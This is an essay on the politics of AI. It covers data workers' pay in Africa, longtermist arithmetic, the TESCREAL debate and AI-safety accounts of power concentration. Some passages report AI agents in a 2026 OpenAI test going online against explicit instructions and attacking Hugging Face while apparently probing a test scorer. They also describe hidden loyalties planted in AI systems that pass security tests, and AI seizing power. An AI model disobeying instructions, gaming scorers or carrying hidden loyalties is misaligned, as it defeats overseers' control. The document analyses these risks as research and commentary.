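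Joan Kinyua, president of Kenya's Data Labelers Association, thinks governments share the blame. In her interview in AI Now Institute's *Reframing Impact* (2026), she complains that governments in the global south give away educated labour without fighting for workers' rights.

### What data workers earn

Data workers label images, rate chatbots' answers and filter out violent or sexual material. The largest technology companies often hire them through other firms. Arends cites SOMO, a Dutch research centre, which counted almost 500 companies that collect and label data for AI. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia together use at least 30 intermediaries.

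*Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (Kgomo, 2025) combined desk research with a questionnaire that received 81 responses. It found data labour in 43 of 55 African countries, and 17 major firms that mainly served North American and European clients. Workers had short contracts and suffered psychological stress and economic instability. Kgomo belongs to the African Content Moderators Union, and the questionnaire reflected unions' organising goals. The study is therefore good evidence that these conditions exist in many places, but poor evidence of how common they are. Other surveys have the same weakness. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026), for example, reached Kenyan data workers through a channel organised by a workers' collective.

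Figures for data workers' pay are scattered. Dias (2026), in *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should be Held Accountable*, puts the average in Brazil at less than $2 an hour. Former Sama workers told CBS News that they had earned $1.50 to $2 an hour before tax, while documents showed that OpenAI had agreed to pay Sama $12.50 an hour for each worker. The workers received between 12% and 16% of that price. The rest had to cover offices, managers and any profit, so these figures alone don't show how much profit Sama made. Sama considers $2 an hour a fair wage for the region, according to BusinessDay.

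Anthropic told the news agency AFP that it requires data labellers to be paid at least $16 an hour (*New Report by AFP*, 2025).

Hourly rates also leave out unpaid time. AlgorithmWatch's *How Algorithmic Systems Govern Kenya’s Content Moderators* explains that moderators can be put "on the bench", meaning they are suspended without pay but remain on call. Kenyan labellers say that the platform Remotasks cut off their accounts in March 2024 without paying what it owed them. Its parent company told AFP that it had closed accounts for breaking its rules and had paid for all completed tasks.

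Many workers don't know whom they work for. Dias describes platforms that give projects nicknames, hide the client and make workers sign confidentiality agreements. She cites a Bureau of Investigative Journalism investigation that found gig workers in Africa had unknowingly helped the US military.

### Whether "colonialism" is the right word

Colonial rule killed people on an enormous scale. In the Congo, King Leopold's agents took hostages and cut off hands to enforce rubber quotas. Using "colonialism" to describe both this and a website's terms of service may rob the word of much of its meaning and understate the violence in the Congo. Couldry and Mejias reply that they are comparing what colonialism achieved, the dispossession of people, and that the methods and degree of violence differ. Hao also accepts that AI companies don't use the open violence of the old empires.

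Their reply doesn't fully remove another difference. A farmer who loses her land can no longer farm it, but a photographer still has her photograph after a company copies it. The photographer does lose control over how it is used, and perhaps income if a model then competes with her, but these real losses are smaller than the farmer's.

Capitalism alone may also explain the facts. Ahmad (2026), in *Labor Power and the Role of Subcontracting in the AI Economy*, says that the pattern may evoke digital colonialism but follows a logic central to capitalism, in which local intermediaries help foreign companies profit from workers. Her example is Cognizant, which stopped moderating content for Meta in 2020, partly because of bad publicity about working conditions at its centre in Arizona. Most of its moderators in Hyderabad moved to another subcontractor, but Ahmad says such transfers there rarely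 improve anything. In the Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, American workers also complain of low wages and unpaid training.

The word "colonial" seems most useful in places like Nairobi, where a former colony supplies the labour and a foreign company can end the arrangement overnight. It adds less to a complaint about a Londoner's browsing history. If capitalism is the whole explanation, better contracts and stronger unions might be enough of a remedy in both Arizona and Nairobi. If the problem is partly colonial, communities also need control over their own data, however well the work pays. Hao admires Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand that built speech recognition for its own language and kept control of the recordings.

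### Whether the work is better than the alternatives

Data work can pay better than other local jobs. In WageIndicator's *Data Labelers Association speaks up for invisible workers*, a Kenyan labeller says he found Remotasks in 2020 while working for an outsourcing firm, earned $10 to $20 an hour, and soon left his job because the platform paid much more. Cook's *Scale AI platform offers US doctors up to $180 an hour* reports that another platform, Outlier, advertises up to $7.50 an hour for work in Tagalog. That is well above the Philippine minimum wage. Cook also mentions a woman whose health kept her at home and who feared losing her only income. A boycott that drove these companies away would hurt people like her.

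Critics can accept all this and still object to the terms. Suppose a worker could earn $1 an hour elsewhere, a client will pay $12.50 an hour for her work, and overheads are $4.50 an hour. Any wage between $1 and $8 leaves both her and the outsourcing company better off. At $2, she gets $1 of the $7 gain and the company gets $6. She is right to take the job, but the company is still taking advantage of how few choices she has.

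Good pay may also be temporary. The Kenyan labeller's earnings fell as more people joined the platform. Advertised maximum rates can mislead too. Someone who earns $7.50 an hour for three hours of tasks, but spends six more hours waiting for them, makes $2.50 an hour overall.

It is hard to say how one country could improve the terms of outsourced work. In 2023 a Kenyan judge temporarily stopped the dismissal of 260 Facebook moderators and barred Meta from moving their work to another contractor. According to Cook, Meta shifted the work to West Africa while the workers continued their fight in Kenya. Defenders of the industry can cite this as proof that strict rules drive jobs away, and critics as proof of dependency. Both are right, which supports making rules that cover many countries at once.

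It remains unclear how often data work is better than the alternatives. WageIndicator's *Pay survey for data workers in Kenya* began because there was little empirical data on what these workers earn. The most useful study would follow people from before they started data work, count their unpaid hours, and compare them with similarly educated neighbours.

### Doubting the companies and doubting the technology

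None of these arguments depends on AI being weak. Brennan and colleagues say their case holds "whether or not" the technology works. In *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us*, published in Liberal Currents, Hagen Blix argues that the political projects behind AI are a bigger problem than exaggeration about it. He mentions DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, which used AI to rewrite federal housing regulations. People who object to DOGE's aims would still object if the software worked better.

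If anything, structural critics have more to fear from AI that works. The journalist Garrison Lovely makes this argument in his book *Obsolete*, reviewed in Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026). He describes artificial general intelligence, AI that could do most economically valuable work, as a machine that produces labour. Owners of such a machine would no longer depend on workers, who can bargain only because somebody needs them.

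Many people on the left doubt both the companies and the technology. In *The AI Con* (2025), Bender and Hanna try to debunk talk of existential risk and describe language models as elaborate autocomplete. The strongest form of that view is that a model learns which words tend to follow which, without contact with the things they refer to, so any understanding comes from the reader. On this view, companies are selling a system that will keep making things up, and talk of superintelligence helps them sell it.

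Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society, coined "criti-hype" in 2021 for criticism that both relies on hype and adds to it. The socialist writer Richard Seymour used the term in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Seymour accepts that people like Coxon are sincere, but thinks their warnings make the products look powerful and give supposedly careful companies a reason to build them before careless ones do. He also fears that the warnings distract from present harms. One such harm, according to Internazionale's *Il panico fa crescere i guadagni* (2026), is that employers can use the prospect of automation to hold down wages before machines can do the work.

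A warning can be true even if it helps a company, so Seymour also argues that a language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat. But a faulty thermostat can overheat a house without wanting anything. The concern in AI safety requires only that a system could keep working towards some result, and find ways around obstacles, when its makers want it to stop.

In the case of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, Seymour points out that OpenAI had connected its agents to tools and relaxed their restrictions for a test, so in his view the agents did what OpenAI had set them up to do. However, the agents went online against explicit instructions. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's scorer worked. OpenAI's decisions explain why the agents were able to attack but not why they disobeyed.

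In *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk*, Phillips (2026) answered Seymour's side of the argument in the same socialist magazine a day later. He grants that Silicon Valley has oversold technologies before and that many predictions of doom have failed, but he thinks a plausible story about who benefits cannot replace examining the evidence. Some of the people raising the alarm, such as Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, have no AI products to sell. Bailey has warned about risks to banks' systems, which are far less severe than extinction, but Phillips says readers can doubt extinction and still expect dangers far greater than the sceptics admit. He wants organised labour and state regulation to confront those dangers together.

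A harsher critique, *The left is missing out on AI*, published in Transformer in 2026, compares the autocomplete argument to the old climate-denial claim that carbon dioxide can't matter much because it makes up only 0.04% of the atmosphere. Both treat a description of how something works as evidence about what it can do. Training a model to predict words across enormous amounts of text may force it to build some representation of the world, and developers now also train models to work through problems step by step.

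This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the word "autocomplete" settles the question. But it is too broad as a verdict on the whole left, because it relies heavily on magazines, a podcast and social media posts. The critic makes an exception for Bernie Sanders, but Lovely and Phillips would need exceptions too.

Beliefs about AI's powers still affect what people on the left fight for. Sanders and the Texas congressman Greg Casar plan a bill that would permanently ban developing superintelligent AI. Lovely's argument gives workers a strong reason to want such a ban. A socialist who shares Seymour's doubts would see little point in banning something that may never exist, and would rather focus on wages and data centres.

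## Aggregate welfare, future people and expert governance

Under the aggregative view, a socialist who has to choose between fighting for wages and fighting for a ban on superintelligence should pick the option with the best total. When the results are uncertain, people who use this method calculate each option's expected value by multiplying the value of each possible result by its probability and adding up the products.

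### The case for adding up

The method rests on impartiality, which implies that a child's death is as bad in Nairobi as in London. Anyone who complains that rich countries disregard Kenyan data workers is appealing to something like this principle. Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley extend it to time in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, arguing that an event's moral importance does not depend on when it happens.

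The number of people a programme saves also matters. If two programmes cost the same, and one saves ten people while the other saves one, a donor who picks the second leaves nine more people to die. She still has to choose between the programmes even if she refuses to compare them.

There is also a political argument that markets and elections neglect disasters that are rare or far off. A company that prevented a pandemic in 2090 could not bill the people it saved, most of whom aren't born yet. People who aren't born yet can't vote either, and a minister who prevents a catastrophe gets little credit because nobody sees what was avoided. The philosopher Karri Heikkinen notes that everyday politics is rarely about anything beyond the next election and that most donations go to people alive now. A structural critic could agree with much of this, since future people are an extreme case of a group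 with no money or power.

Effective altruists usually compare causes by scale, neglectedness and tractability. In a version that the careers charity 80,000 Hours popularised, the three multiply together:

good done per extra dollar = (good done per % of the problem solved) × (% of the problem solved per % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources per extra dollar)

The first term is scale, the second tractability and the third neglectedness. Suppose one disease kills a million people, the world spends $1 billion on it, and doubling that would prevent 10% of the deaths. The extra money would save one life per $10,000. A second disease kills half as many people, and doubling the spending on it would prevent only 2% of the deaths because it is harder to treat. But the world spends only $10 million on it, so the extra money would save one life per $1,000, or ten times as many lives per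 dollar as for the first disease.

This test usually favours causes that few people support, because the first people to work on a problem tend to take the easiest opportunities. In political campaigns, however, later recruits can matter more than early ones. A union with a tenth of a warehouse's staff may win nothing, while one with two-thirds can stop the lorries. The formula can account for this if someone estimates the effect, but a donor who simply prefers neglected causes will miss it.

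### How the future comes to dominate

The philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and one that kills everybody. Most people think the greater difference is between peace and the first war. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was far greater, because the second also prevents every later generation from existing.

Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) estimates that if Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, at least 10^16 more people could live lives of normal length. Suppose a programme cuts the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point, or 10^-8. This is worth 80 lives if only the 8 billion people now alive count, and 100 million if 10^16 future lives count. Bostrom concludes that reducing existential risk should be the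 dominant consideration whenever people act out of impersonal concern for humanity as a whole, though he calls this a rule of thumb and accepts that there are other moral ends.

*The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) turned the argument into a comparison of ways to spend money. Strong longtermism is the view that the most important feature of our actions today is their effect on the far future, which Greaves and MacAskill take to begin perhaps a century from now. Their benchmark for doing good in the present is malaria bednets, which save a life for about $4,000. Their estimates of the number of future lives range from 10^14, if humanity stays on Earth and lasts about as long as a typical mammal species, to 10^45, if digital minds fill the Milky Way.

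At the benchmark price, $1 billion of bednets saves 250,000 people. With the smallest of those future populations, $1 billion spent on preventing extinction would do as much good if it cut the risk by a quarter of a millionth of one percentage point. If only living people count, it would have to cut the risk by about 1 in 32,000. That is a much larger reduction, but somebody who thinks AI could well kill everyone within decades might believe that good safety research can achieve it, and so could work on preventing extinction without being a longtermist.

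Greaves and MacAskill's main argument doesn't require sacrificing living people for the sake of imaginary ones, which critics often suspect longtermists would do. It relies only on far-future benefits that people can get without net harm in the near future. This condition still allows harm to some people if others gain more.

### What the 100 million depends on

The result is very sensitive to its premises. The table shows what the same 10^-8 cut is worth under different assumptions.

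| Assumption | Value of the cut, in lives |
|---|---|
| All 10^16 future lives count fully | 100 million |
| Only people now alive count | 80 |
| Future lives count 1% less for each year of delay | 80 + about 10 |
| Every later century carries a 20% risk of extinction | 80 + about 40 |
| Changes in probability smaller than one in a million count for nothing | 0 |

Discounting has a large effect because it compounds. At 1% a year, one death today matters as much as about 21,000 deaths a thousand years from now, which is hard to defend if the victims differ only in when they were born. Economists often discount future money because people will probably be richer, but that is no reason to discount their lives. Andreas Mogensen has suggested that discounting might be justified by the partiality ordinary morality allows. People may favour their own children over strangers, so perhaps each generation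 may care somewhat less about every generation further removed from it.

The second row follows from a person-affecting ethics, in which an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody. People who never exist cannot lose anything. As Southan (2022) explains, Greaves and MacAskill reply that the case for longtermism can also rest on improving future lives while keeping the number of people roughly the same. Preventing a permanent dictatorship would be an example. But almost anything that changes the course of history also changes who meets whom and which children are born. Someone who holds the person-affecting view strictly can therefore answer that the freer future would contain different people, so preventing the dictatorship would not make any of them better off.

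David Thorstad argues in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that estimates like Bostrom's are too high, partly because they leave out cumulative risk. To reach 10^16 lives, humanity has to survive ten million more centuries. If each century has a 20% chance of being the last, humanity can expect only about four more after surviving this one. At Bostrom's rate of a billion lives per century, that is 4 billion future people, and the 10^-8 cut in risk saves 40 of them. Oddly, this means that the more dangerous someone thinks later centuries will be, the less value they should place on making this one safer. Longtermists can answer that the danger will fall sharply once humanity has learned to control its new technologies. But to keep Bostrom's figure, the risk would have to fall to about one in ten million per century, and longtermists would need a separate argument for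 so large a drop.

Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that their case may depend on how people treat very small probabilities. Most people would refuse to hand a stranger their wallet for a one-in-a-trillion chance of a reward, however large. But a rule that ignores small probabilities would lead people to fund none of a hundred thousand programmes that each cut the risk by 10^-8, even though together they would cut it by a tenth of a percentage point.

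Even if every premise holds, the standard case for longtermism doesn't show that the far future should decide every question. Greaves and Tarsney (2023) point out in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* that this case concerns a small set of risks and choices. It gives little help, for instance, to a judge deciding how to use a risk score.

### From the ethics to a politics

This arithmetic does not show how to reduce the risk. Bostrom suggests that the most cost-effective step may be to pay for analysis of existential risks and possible ways to reduce them. Many people who accept his ethics have gone on to advise officials, fund specialists and set up research institutes. This is technocratic governance, and it depends on the further beliefs that a small number of officials and developers will make the decisions that matter, and that they will listen to good advice even when it costs powerful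 companies money. It also helps if the specialists know what to recommend and their funders' ties to AI companies don't influence their advice.

The aggregative view can favour either expert institutions or mass campaigns, depending on beliefs about how power works. Suppose a donor can spend $10 million on either a policy institute or a mass campaign for the same safety law. If the institute would raise the law's chances by two percentage points and the campaign by five, the view favours the campaign. If the campaign would make the issue partisan and sink the law, the view favours the institute. Democratic objections to expert rule can also count, because a law that people resent may not last.

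Not all the history that longtermists cite favours experts. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill treats the abolition of slavery as a leading example of a moral change with lasting effects. He draws on the historian Christopher Leslie Brown, who argues that abolition was not inevitable and that a moral revolution made slavery unacceptable while it was still hugely profitable. Revolts by enslaved people, petitions and boycotts all helped to bring abolition about. That makes abolition an odd reason to found a policy institute. Arms control is a better reason, because diplomats and scientists negotiated technical limits, though public protest influenced that as well.

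Longtermists have considered other institutions. The Global Priorities Institute at Oxford, where Greaves and MacAskill wrote their paper, also published Schmidt and Juijn's *Economic inequality and the long-term future*. If inequality damages institutions for centuries, a longtermist has reason to support large-scale redistribution. Longtermists and structural critics differ more deeply over what institutions are for. Jacob Barrett's *Social Beneficence* challenges the common assumption in political philosophy that justice comes before every other virtue of institutions, including the good they do. Many structural critics would refuse to give up that assumption.

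### The institutional critique and the reply

*Stop the Robot Apocalypse*, the philosopher Amia Srinivasan's 2015 review of MacAskill's *Doing Good Better*, is the best-known attack on effective altruism's politics and predates the quarrel over AI. Srinivasan complained that effective altruists ask what one person with spare money should do next, take existing institutions more or less as given, and try to understand power mainly so that they can work alongside it. A donor who asks only where her next $4,000 will do the most good may never ask why some people own so much while others can't afford a bednet.

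Alice Crary went further in *Against 'Effective Altruism'* (2021), objecting to the detached standpoint from which effective altruists try to rank everything. She argues that a person often has to be engaged in a situation, and sensitive to what matters in it, to see that it is unjust. Someone counting injuries in a warehouse, for example, could record that each worker's pain is small and miss that the managers are humiliating all of them.

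Iason Gabriel, who later joined DeepMind, surveyed such objections more sympathetically in *Effective Altruism and its Critics* (2017). Some concern justice. In one of his cases, a donor can help two villages equally or give everything to one for a slightly larger total benefit. Maximising the total would mean leaving the other village with nothing. Other objections concern evidence, because effective altruists like randomised trials, which suit bednets better than campaigns to change a tax system. Gabriel thought the movement could meet some of the objections by widening its methods and values, and the prioritarian weighting described earlier is one way to do that.

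In *The Institutional Critique of Effective Altruism* (2018), Brian Berkey replies that nothing in effective altruism rules out systemic change. If overthrowing an institution would do the most good, effective altruists should help to overthrow it. Critics who say it would are making an empirical claim, which effective altruists can accept if the evidence is good enough. It is much harder to defend the view that people should attack institutions even when something else would help the victims more. Jeff McMahan made a related point against Srinivasan in 2016, writing that he is neither a community nor a state and can decide only what he himself will do.

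Berkey seems right about the principle, but estimates of political change are so fragile that agreement on the principle may settle little. Nobody can tell a 1% chance of political victory from a 2% chance, yet that difference can determine whether a campaign saves lives for less money than bednets do. A $10 million campaign for a law that would prevent 200,000 deaths would cost $2,500 per expected life saved if it had a 2% chance of success, which is less than bednets cost, but $5,000 if it had a 1% chance, which is more.

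Effective altruists can't dismiss such campaigns merely because the evidence is weak, since the evidence for most work on existential risk is no better. Someone who will fund AI safety based on informed guesses should be willing to consider funding a union or a tenants' movement on the same basis. Open Philanthropy, a large effective altruist funder now called Coefficient Giving, supported criminal justice reform in the United States for years before making the programme independent in 2021. This counts against the claim that the movement ignores institutions, though critics will notice that the work on AI stayed in-house. It would help if funders published their estimates for the political campaigns they turned down, so that outsiders could check whether they asked for stronger evidence from some causes than from others.

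### The TESCREAL thesis

Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, a former longtermist, give a more hostile explanation. In a 2024 paper they grouped seven movements under the acronym TESCREAL: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to enhance humans with technology. Extropians and cosmists hope that enhanced or artificial minds will spread through space. Singularitarians expect machines to surpass human intelligence fairly soon.

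Gebru and Torres argue that these movements have common origins, overlapping members and a shared vision of utopia. In the summary on DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, they trace the values behind much of the pursuit of artificial general intelligence to Anglo-American eugenics, the twentieth-century movement to improve the population by controlling who had children. They say that, as a result, racism, ableism and other discriminatory attitudes remain widespread among the people building AI, and that the systems these people build harm marginalised groups and centralise power. In *TESCREAL*, Torres says the thesis explains the "root causes" of the race between AI companies, while other critics address its consequences. *Whose Safety?* (2026) applies the thesis to anti-Blackness, arguing that the utopia is promised as liberation for all humanity but has no real place for Black people.

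Some of the historical link between transhumanism and eugenics is well documented. The biologist Julian Huxley popularised the word "transhumanism" in the 1950s and was president of Britain's Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. The University of Fribourg describes him as an ardent eugenicist and transhumanism's intellectual father. In 1962 he was still warning that civilisation was becoming "dysgenic", meaning that people's inherited qualities were getting worse. The theologian Oliver Dürr also traces the movement to eugenics in *Transhumanism*.

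In a 1996 email to an extropian mailing list, Bostrom wrote that Black people were less intelligent than White people and used a racial slur. He apologised in 2023. In a 2002 paper on existential risks, he discussed the possibility that less intellectually able people would have more children, but he expected other developments to make the question irrelevant long before it mattered.

These ideas are also connected to AI companies. Sam Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in artificial general intelligence, helped DeepMind find funding, and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. This supports the claim that these ideas helped start the AI race, but it doesn't show that eugenics came with them, or that they keep the race going now that there is so much money in it.

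The usual objection is that the thesis argues from guilt by association. *Against TESCREALISM*, a blog post, compares this to condemning somebody because his great-great-grandfather was a eugenicist. The objection is a good one, because people can use a method or accept an idea without sharing its inventor's motives. Francis Galton, Karl Pearson and Ronald Fisher were eugenicists who founded much of modern statistics, which researchers now use to show that software discriminates against Black patients.

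Gebru and Torres would be committing the fallacy if they rejected longtermism only because of its ancestry. But they also claim that discriminatory attitudes survive and affect products. The history is relevant background for that claim, but the claim still needs present-day evidence, and some of that evidence suggests other causes. The face-analysis products that Gebru tested in 2018 came from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, and the hospital algorithm that underrated Black patients' needs was designed to predict costs. Unrepresentative data and unequal access to care explain those failures without any influence from visions of a posthuman utopia.

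The writer Ozy Brennan concedes in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* that the label identifies shared premises an outsider could miss. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research and Andreessen wants to speed it up, but both assume that AI will largely determine the future and that minds descended from humanity should spread to the stars. Brennan objects that Torres treats anyone who holds one of these beliefs as holding them all, when many effective altruists worry about AI but have no interest in transhumanism. Large effective altruist funders also divide their money between present and future people. Philosophers who disagree about longtermism work together too. Thorstad edited *Essays on Longtermism* (2025) with Greaves and Barrett, and the contributors include supporters and critics.

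Brennan also says that the real disagreement is about facts, and that philosophy "doesn't really enter into it". That goes too far, because the philosophy matters a lot to people who think the danger is small, even if it matters little to those who think it is great. If AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone alive, the expected loss is 800 million people, which is reason enough to take the risk seriously without any theory about future generations. At one in a million, the expected loss is 8,000 living people, which would put AI well behind malaria. Counting 10^16 future lives as well raises the expected loss to 10 billion, enough to put AI first again.

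Some longtermists accept parts of the criticism. *Noticing the skulls longtermism edition*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls it "farcical" to equate transhumanism with eugenics, but concedes that some longtermist proposals could worsen inequality and that the movement has a gender and racial imbalance. According to Bristow and colleagues, critics also explain the interest in extinction by arguing that AI is unlikely to harm members of an elite unless it harms everyone else first. This explanation doesn't depend on a historical link to eugenics, and it fits the structural view better because it starts from people's position in society.

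The TESCREAL thesis fits that view awkwardly. It explains a powerful industry largely by what its founders believe, whereas the political economists of the last section explain it by ownership and profit. In Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres accepts that profit drives Microsoft and Google but calls it "only part of the picture". Looking at companies with few ties to these movements could show how large a part. One such company, DeepSeek in Hangzhou, has also made artificial general intelligence its goal. If companies like it race just as hard and neglect the same people, the founders' philosophy explains less than Gebru and Torres think.

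## How AI safety researchers explain concentrated power

Some AI safety researchers explain the concentration of power without reference to founders' beliefs. Three such accounts, which appeared between January and April 2025, share the premise that governments and companies treat ordinary people fairly well partly because they need workers, soldiers and taxpayers. If AI can do the work and the fighting, much of that need disappears.

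### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues describe how people could lose control of their societies without any AI system trying to seize power. People influence the economy, the state and culture partly on purpose, by voting, striking or boycotting, and partly because none of these can run without them. Wages account for about 60% of American GDP and consumer spending for about 70%, so the economy mostly consists of people making things for one another. States need people to pay taxes and staff offices. Even a dictator needs people to run his secret police, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd.

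The process starts when companies replace staff with cheaper AI because they would otherwise lose to rivals that do. Wages shrink as a share of the economy, so consumers have less influence over what gets made. Governments collect more from AI profits and less from workers, so they gain less by keeping citizens educated and content. If a government gets 60% of its revenue from taxes on wages, a strike by half the workforce would cost it 30% of its revenue. If wage taxes bring in only 10%, the same strike would cost it 5%, and the government can wait it out.

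Meanwhile AI takes over surveillance, policing and the drafting of laws, which leaves fewer officials who could refuse an order. In culture, an ideology that ruined its followers used to die out with them, but AI systems could keep spreading it. Each change makes the others harder to stop, because companies can spend their profits from automation on lobbying and persuasion. Wages may also be a misleading signal. In one scenario that Kulveit and colleagues adapt from economists' simulations, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete.

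In the milder outcome, people are comfortable but have no say. In the worse one, AI systems outbid them for land and energy until people can't afford to live. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) presents the worse outcome as a flowchart from lost jobs to unaffordable necessities, and recommends ensuring that people's needs are met. This recommendation doesn't address their lack of say. Kulveit and colleagues warn that people who live on state payments depend on a government that no longer depends on them.

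"Gradual Disempowerment" proposes measuring humans' loss of influence, for example by tracking AI's share of GDP and how many major corporate decisions AI makes. It also proposes requiring human oversight of critical decisions, taxing AI revenue, restricting AI ownership of assets, and developing AI delegates that argue for a person's interests. But it predicts that limits on AI would mostly be stopgaps, since companies and countries gain by evading them, and acknowledges that nobody has a "concrete plausible plan" for preventing the loss of influence.

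The least supported step in the argument is that people who lose their jobs to AI will also lose political power. They would still have the vote for some time, and they could use it to stop the process. Kulveit and colleagues answer that economic power can corrupt politics and culture, as when the tobacco industry influenced both for decades. Yet many governments eventually restricted smoking without being forced to by strikes. The example is good evidence that companies can delay regulation. Whether a delay would be disastrous in the case of AI depends on how quickly the loss of control became irreversible.

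Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, makes a similar objection in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026). He says that every feedback loop in the account makes the danger worse and none provokes resistance. He calls this technological determinism, the belief that technology follows its own logic and society adapts. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of technology opening a door that people can choose whether to go through. He also points out that people act on what they expect, so a rumour that a bank will fail can make it fail. Fear of AI might therefore cause major conflict before AI can do what people fear.

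Recent politics partly supports him. Sanders and Bannon were already demanding restrictions on AI in September 2026, when most people still had jobs. But he is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do ask whether people would notice and coordinate. They doubt it mainly because the companies that gain from automation would be trying to influence the governments and voters that might stop it. A country that chose not to automate would also have to compete with those that did. Conflict doesn't always help the public either, because governments often take emergency powers in a crisis and keep them.

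### AI-enabled coups

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar are more worried about particular people taking power on purpose. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which they wrote for the research organisation Forethought, starts from the fact that a would-be dictator needs many people's help. Soldiers have to obey him, officials have to keep the ministries running, and any of them can refuse or warn somebody.

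AI could remove that restraint in several ways. A president or general could replace staff with systems that obey only him. The head of an AI company could build a hidden loyalty into systems that other people deploy, such as military robots that pass every security test and later turn on the government. Or a few insiders could keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it for hacking, persuasion, planning and weapons design until nobody could stop them. Davidson and his co-authors think this could happen even in established democracies.

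To prevent AI-enabled coups, AI safety researchers mostly propose checks and balances. They say developers should prohibit their systems from helping with a coup, audit them for hidden loyalties, and give several parties access to the most powerful systems. Governments should set rules for their own use of AI, oversee developers, and buy critical systems from more than one supplier. A structural critic could support all these measures and still object that they protect today's distribution of power from a usurper without making it fairer.

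The argument is weakest on loyalty. A plotter needs AI that will obey him, and only him, during an event he can't fully rehearse. In July 2026 OpenAI could not get its agents to follow explicit instructions during a test. That should discourage a careful plotter, but a reckless one could still do harm. One commenter in the discussion of *AI-enabled coups* on the web forum LessWrong argues that anyone who attempted such a coup would make it much easier for AI systems to seize power themselves, because he would have to trust them and couldn't easily use people to control them.

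Past coups depended on human supporters, so their failure in stable democracies is little help in judging the risk from a plotter who needs almost none. A more useful test would be to have one team plant a hidden loyalty in a model and see whether independent auditors can find it.

### The intelligence curse

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) are more concerned with neglect than with plots to seize power. They argue that powerful organisations care about people who bring in money or can threaten their hold on power. For example, governments build schools because educated workers pay more tax, and Silicon Valley companies offered free meals and laundry because good programmers were scarce.

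They expect AI to replace office workers from the bottom up. Companies would first stop hiring juniors, then lay off the layers above them, until some had only executives left, or no one. They also expect money to become more powerful. Today an investor has to find a brilliant researcher and persuade her to take the job, but in future the investor could pay to run a thousand copies of a brilliant AI. People without capital would then have almost no way to rise, and those who already had it would stay on top.

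Drago and Laine argue that even if people will always want human teachers, as a common reply has it, someone still has to pay them. If educated citizens no longer bring in revenue, governments have less reason to fund schools, and parents without wages can't pay the fees.

Drago and Laine support their argument with older examples of technology changing who matters. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite could fight with bronze weapons, and that elite dominated everyone else. Iron later armed whole armies of ordinary men, and power spread more widely. They think AI could reverse that change.

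Drago and Laine's plan has three parts, which they call "avert", "diffuse" and "democratize". Governments and engineers should first make the world harder to attack, for instance by screening orders for synthetic DNA and rewriting insecure software. Developers should build AI that assists workers instead of replacing them, and later AI agents that each earn money for one person. Stronger democratic institutions should keep governments answerable once few people have jobs. They would also ban AI systems from owning assets or sitting on company boards.

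Drago and Laine intend the first part to protect liberty as well as lives, because they fear that a catastrophe would lead frightened governments to centralise control over AI. They reject Bostrom's "High-tech Panopticon", an imagined system in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and AI watches the footage. Bostrom compares the tag to the ankle tags that some countries use in place of prison. On surveillance, Drago and Laine are much closer to Browne and Benjamin than to Bostrom, the best-known longtermist.

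The second part depends on having time. In April 2025 they calculated that if the current doubling time of about seven months held, it would be almost seven years before AI could complete month-long software tasks with 80% reliability, though they expected progress to speed up. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute put the doubling time closer to four months, which would cut the wait to about four years. Drago also has a business interest here. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Breaking the Intelligence Curse (with Luke Drago)* (2025), he co-founded Workshop Labs, which is developing a privacy-preserving approach to AI.

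Diffusion may not spread power for long. Drago and Laine argue that the personal computer made computing a decentralising force. But it also made Microsoft rich, and Microsoft now rents out much of the computing power that AI needs. Most people own a computer or a phone but have no say in what Microsoft does.

### Whether oil states are a fair comparison

The name "intelligence curse" comes from the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to have worse government and poorer citizens than countries with more varied economies. Political scientists call a country that gets most of its income from such resources a rentier state. The Democratic Republic of Congo has more than $24 trillion worth of untapped minerals, yet in 2024 an estimated 73.5% of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day. Drago and Laine argue that rulers who get their money from natural resources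 have no financial reason to educate their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues make the same comparison more briefly.

Norway is the obvious exception. Its oil fund holds over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 for each citizen, and its people are among the healthiest and best educated in the world. Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their revenue. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. They say the curse is taking hold once a country's sources of revenue look more like those of Norway, which gets about 30% from oil, Saudi Arabia, which gets 75%, or Congo, which gets about a third from mining. But Norway and Congo get similar shares of their revenue from natural resources and treat their citizens very differently, so revenue share alone can't determine how a government treats its people.

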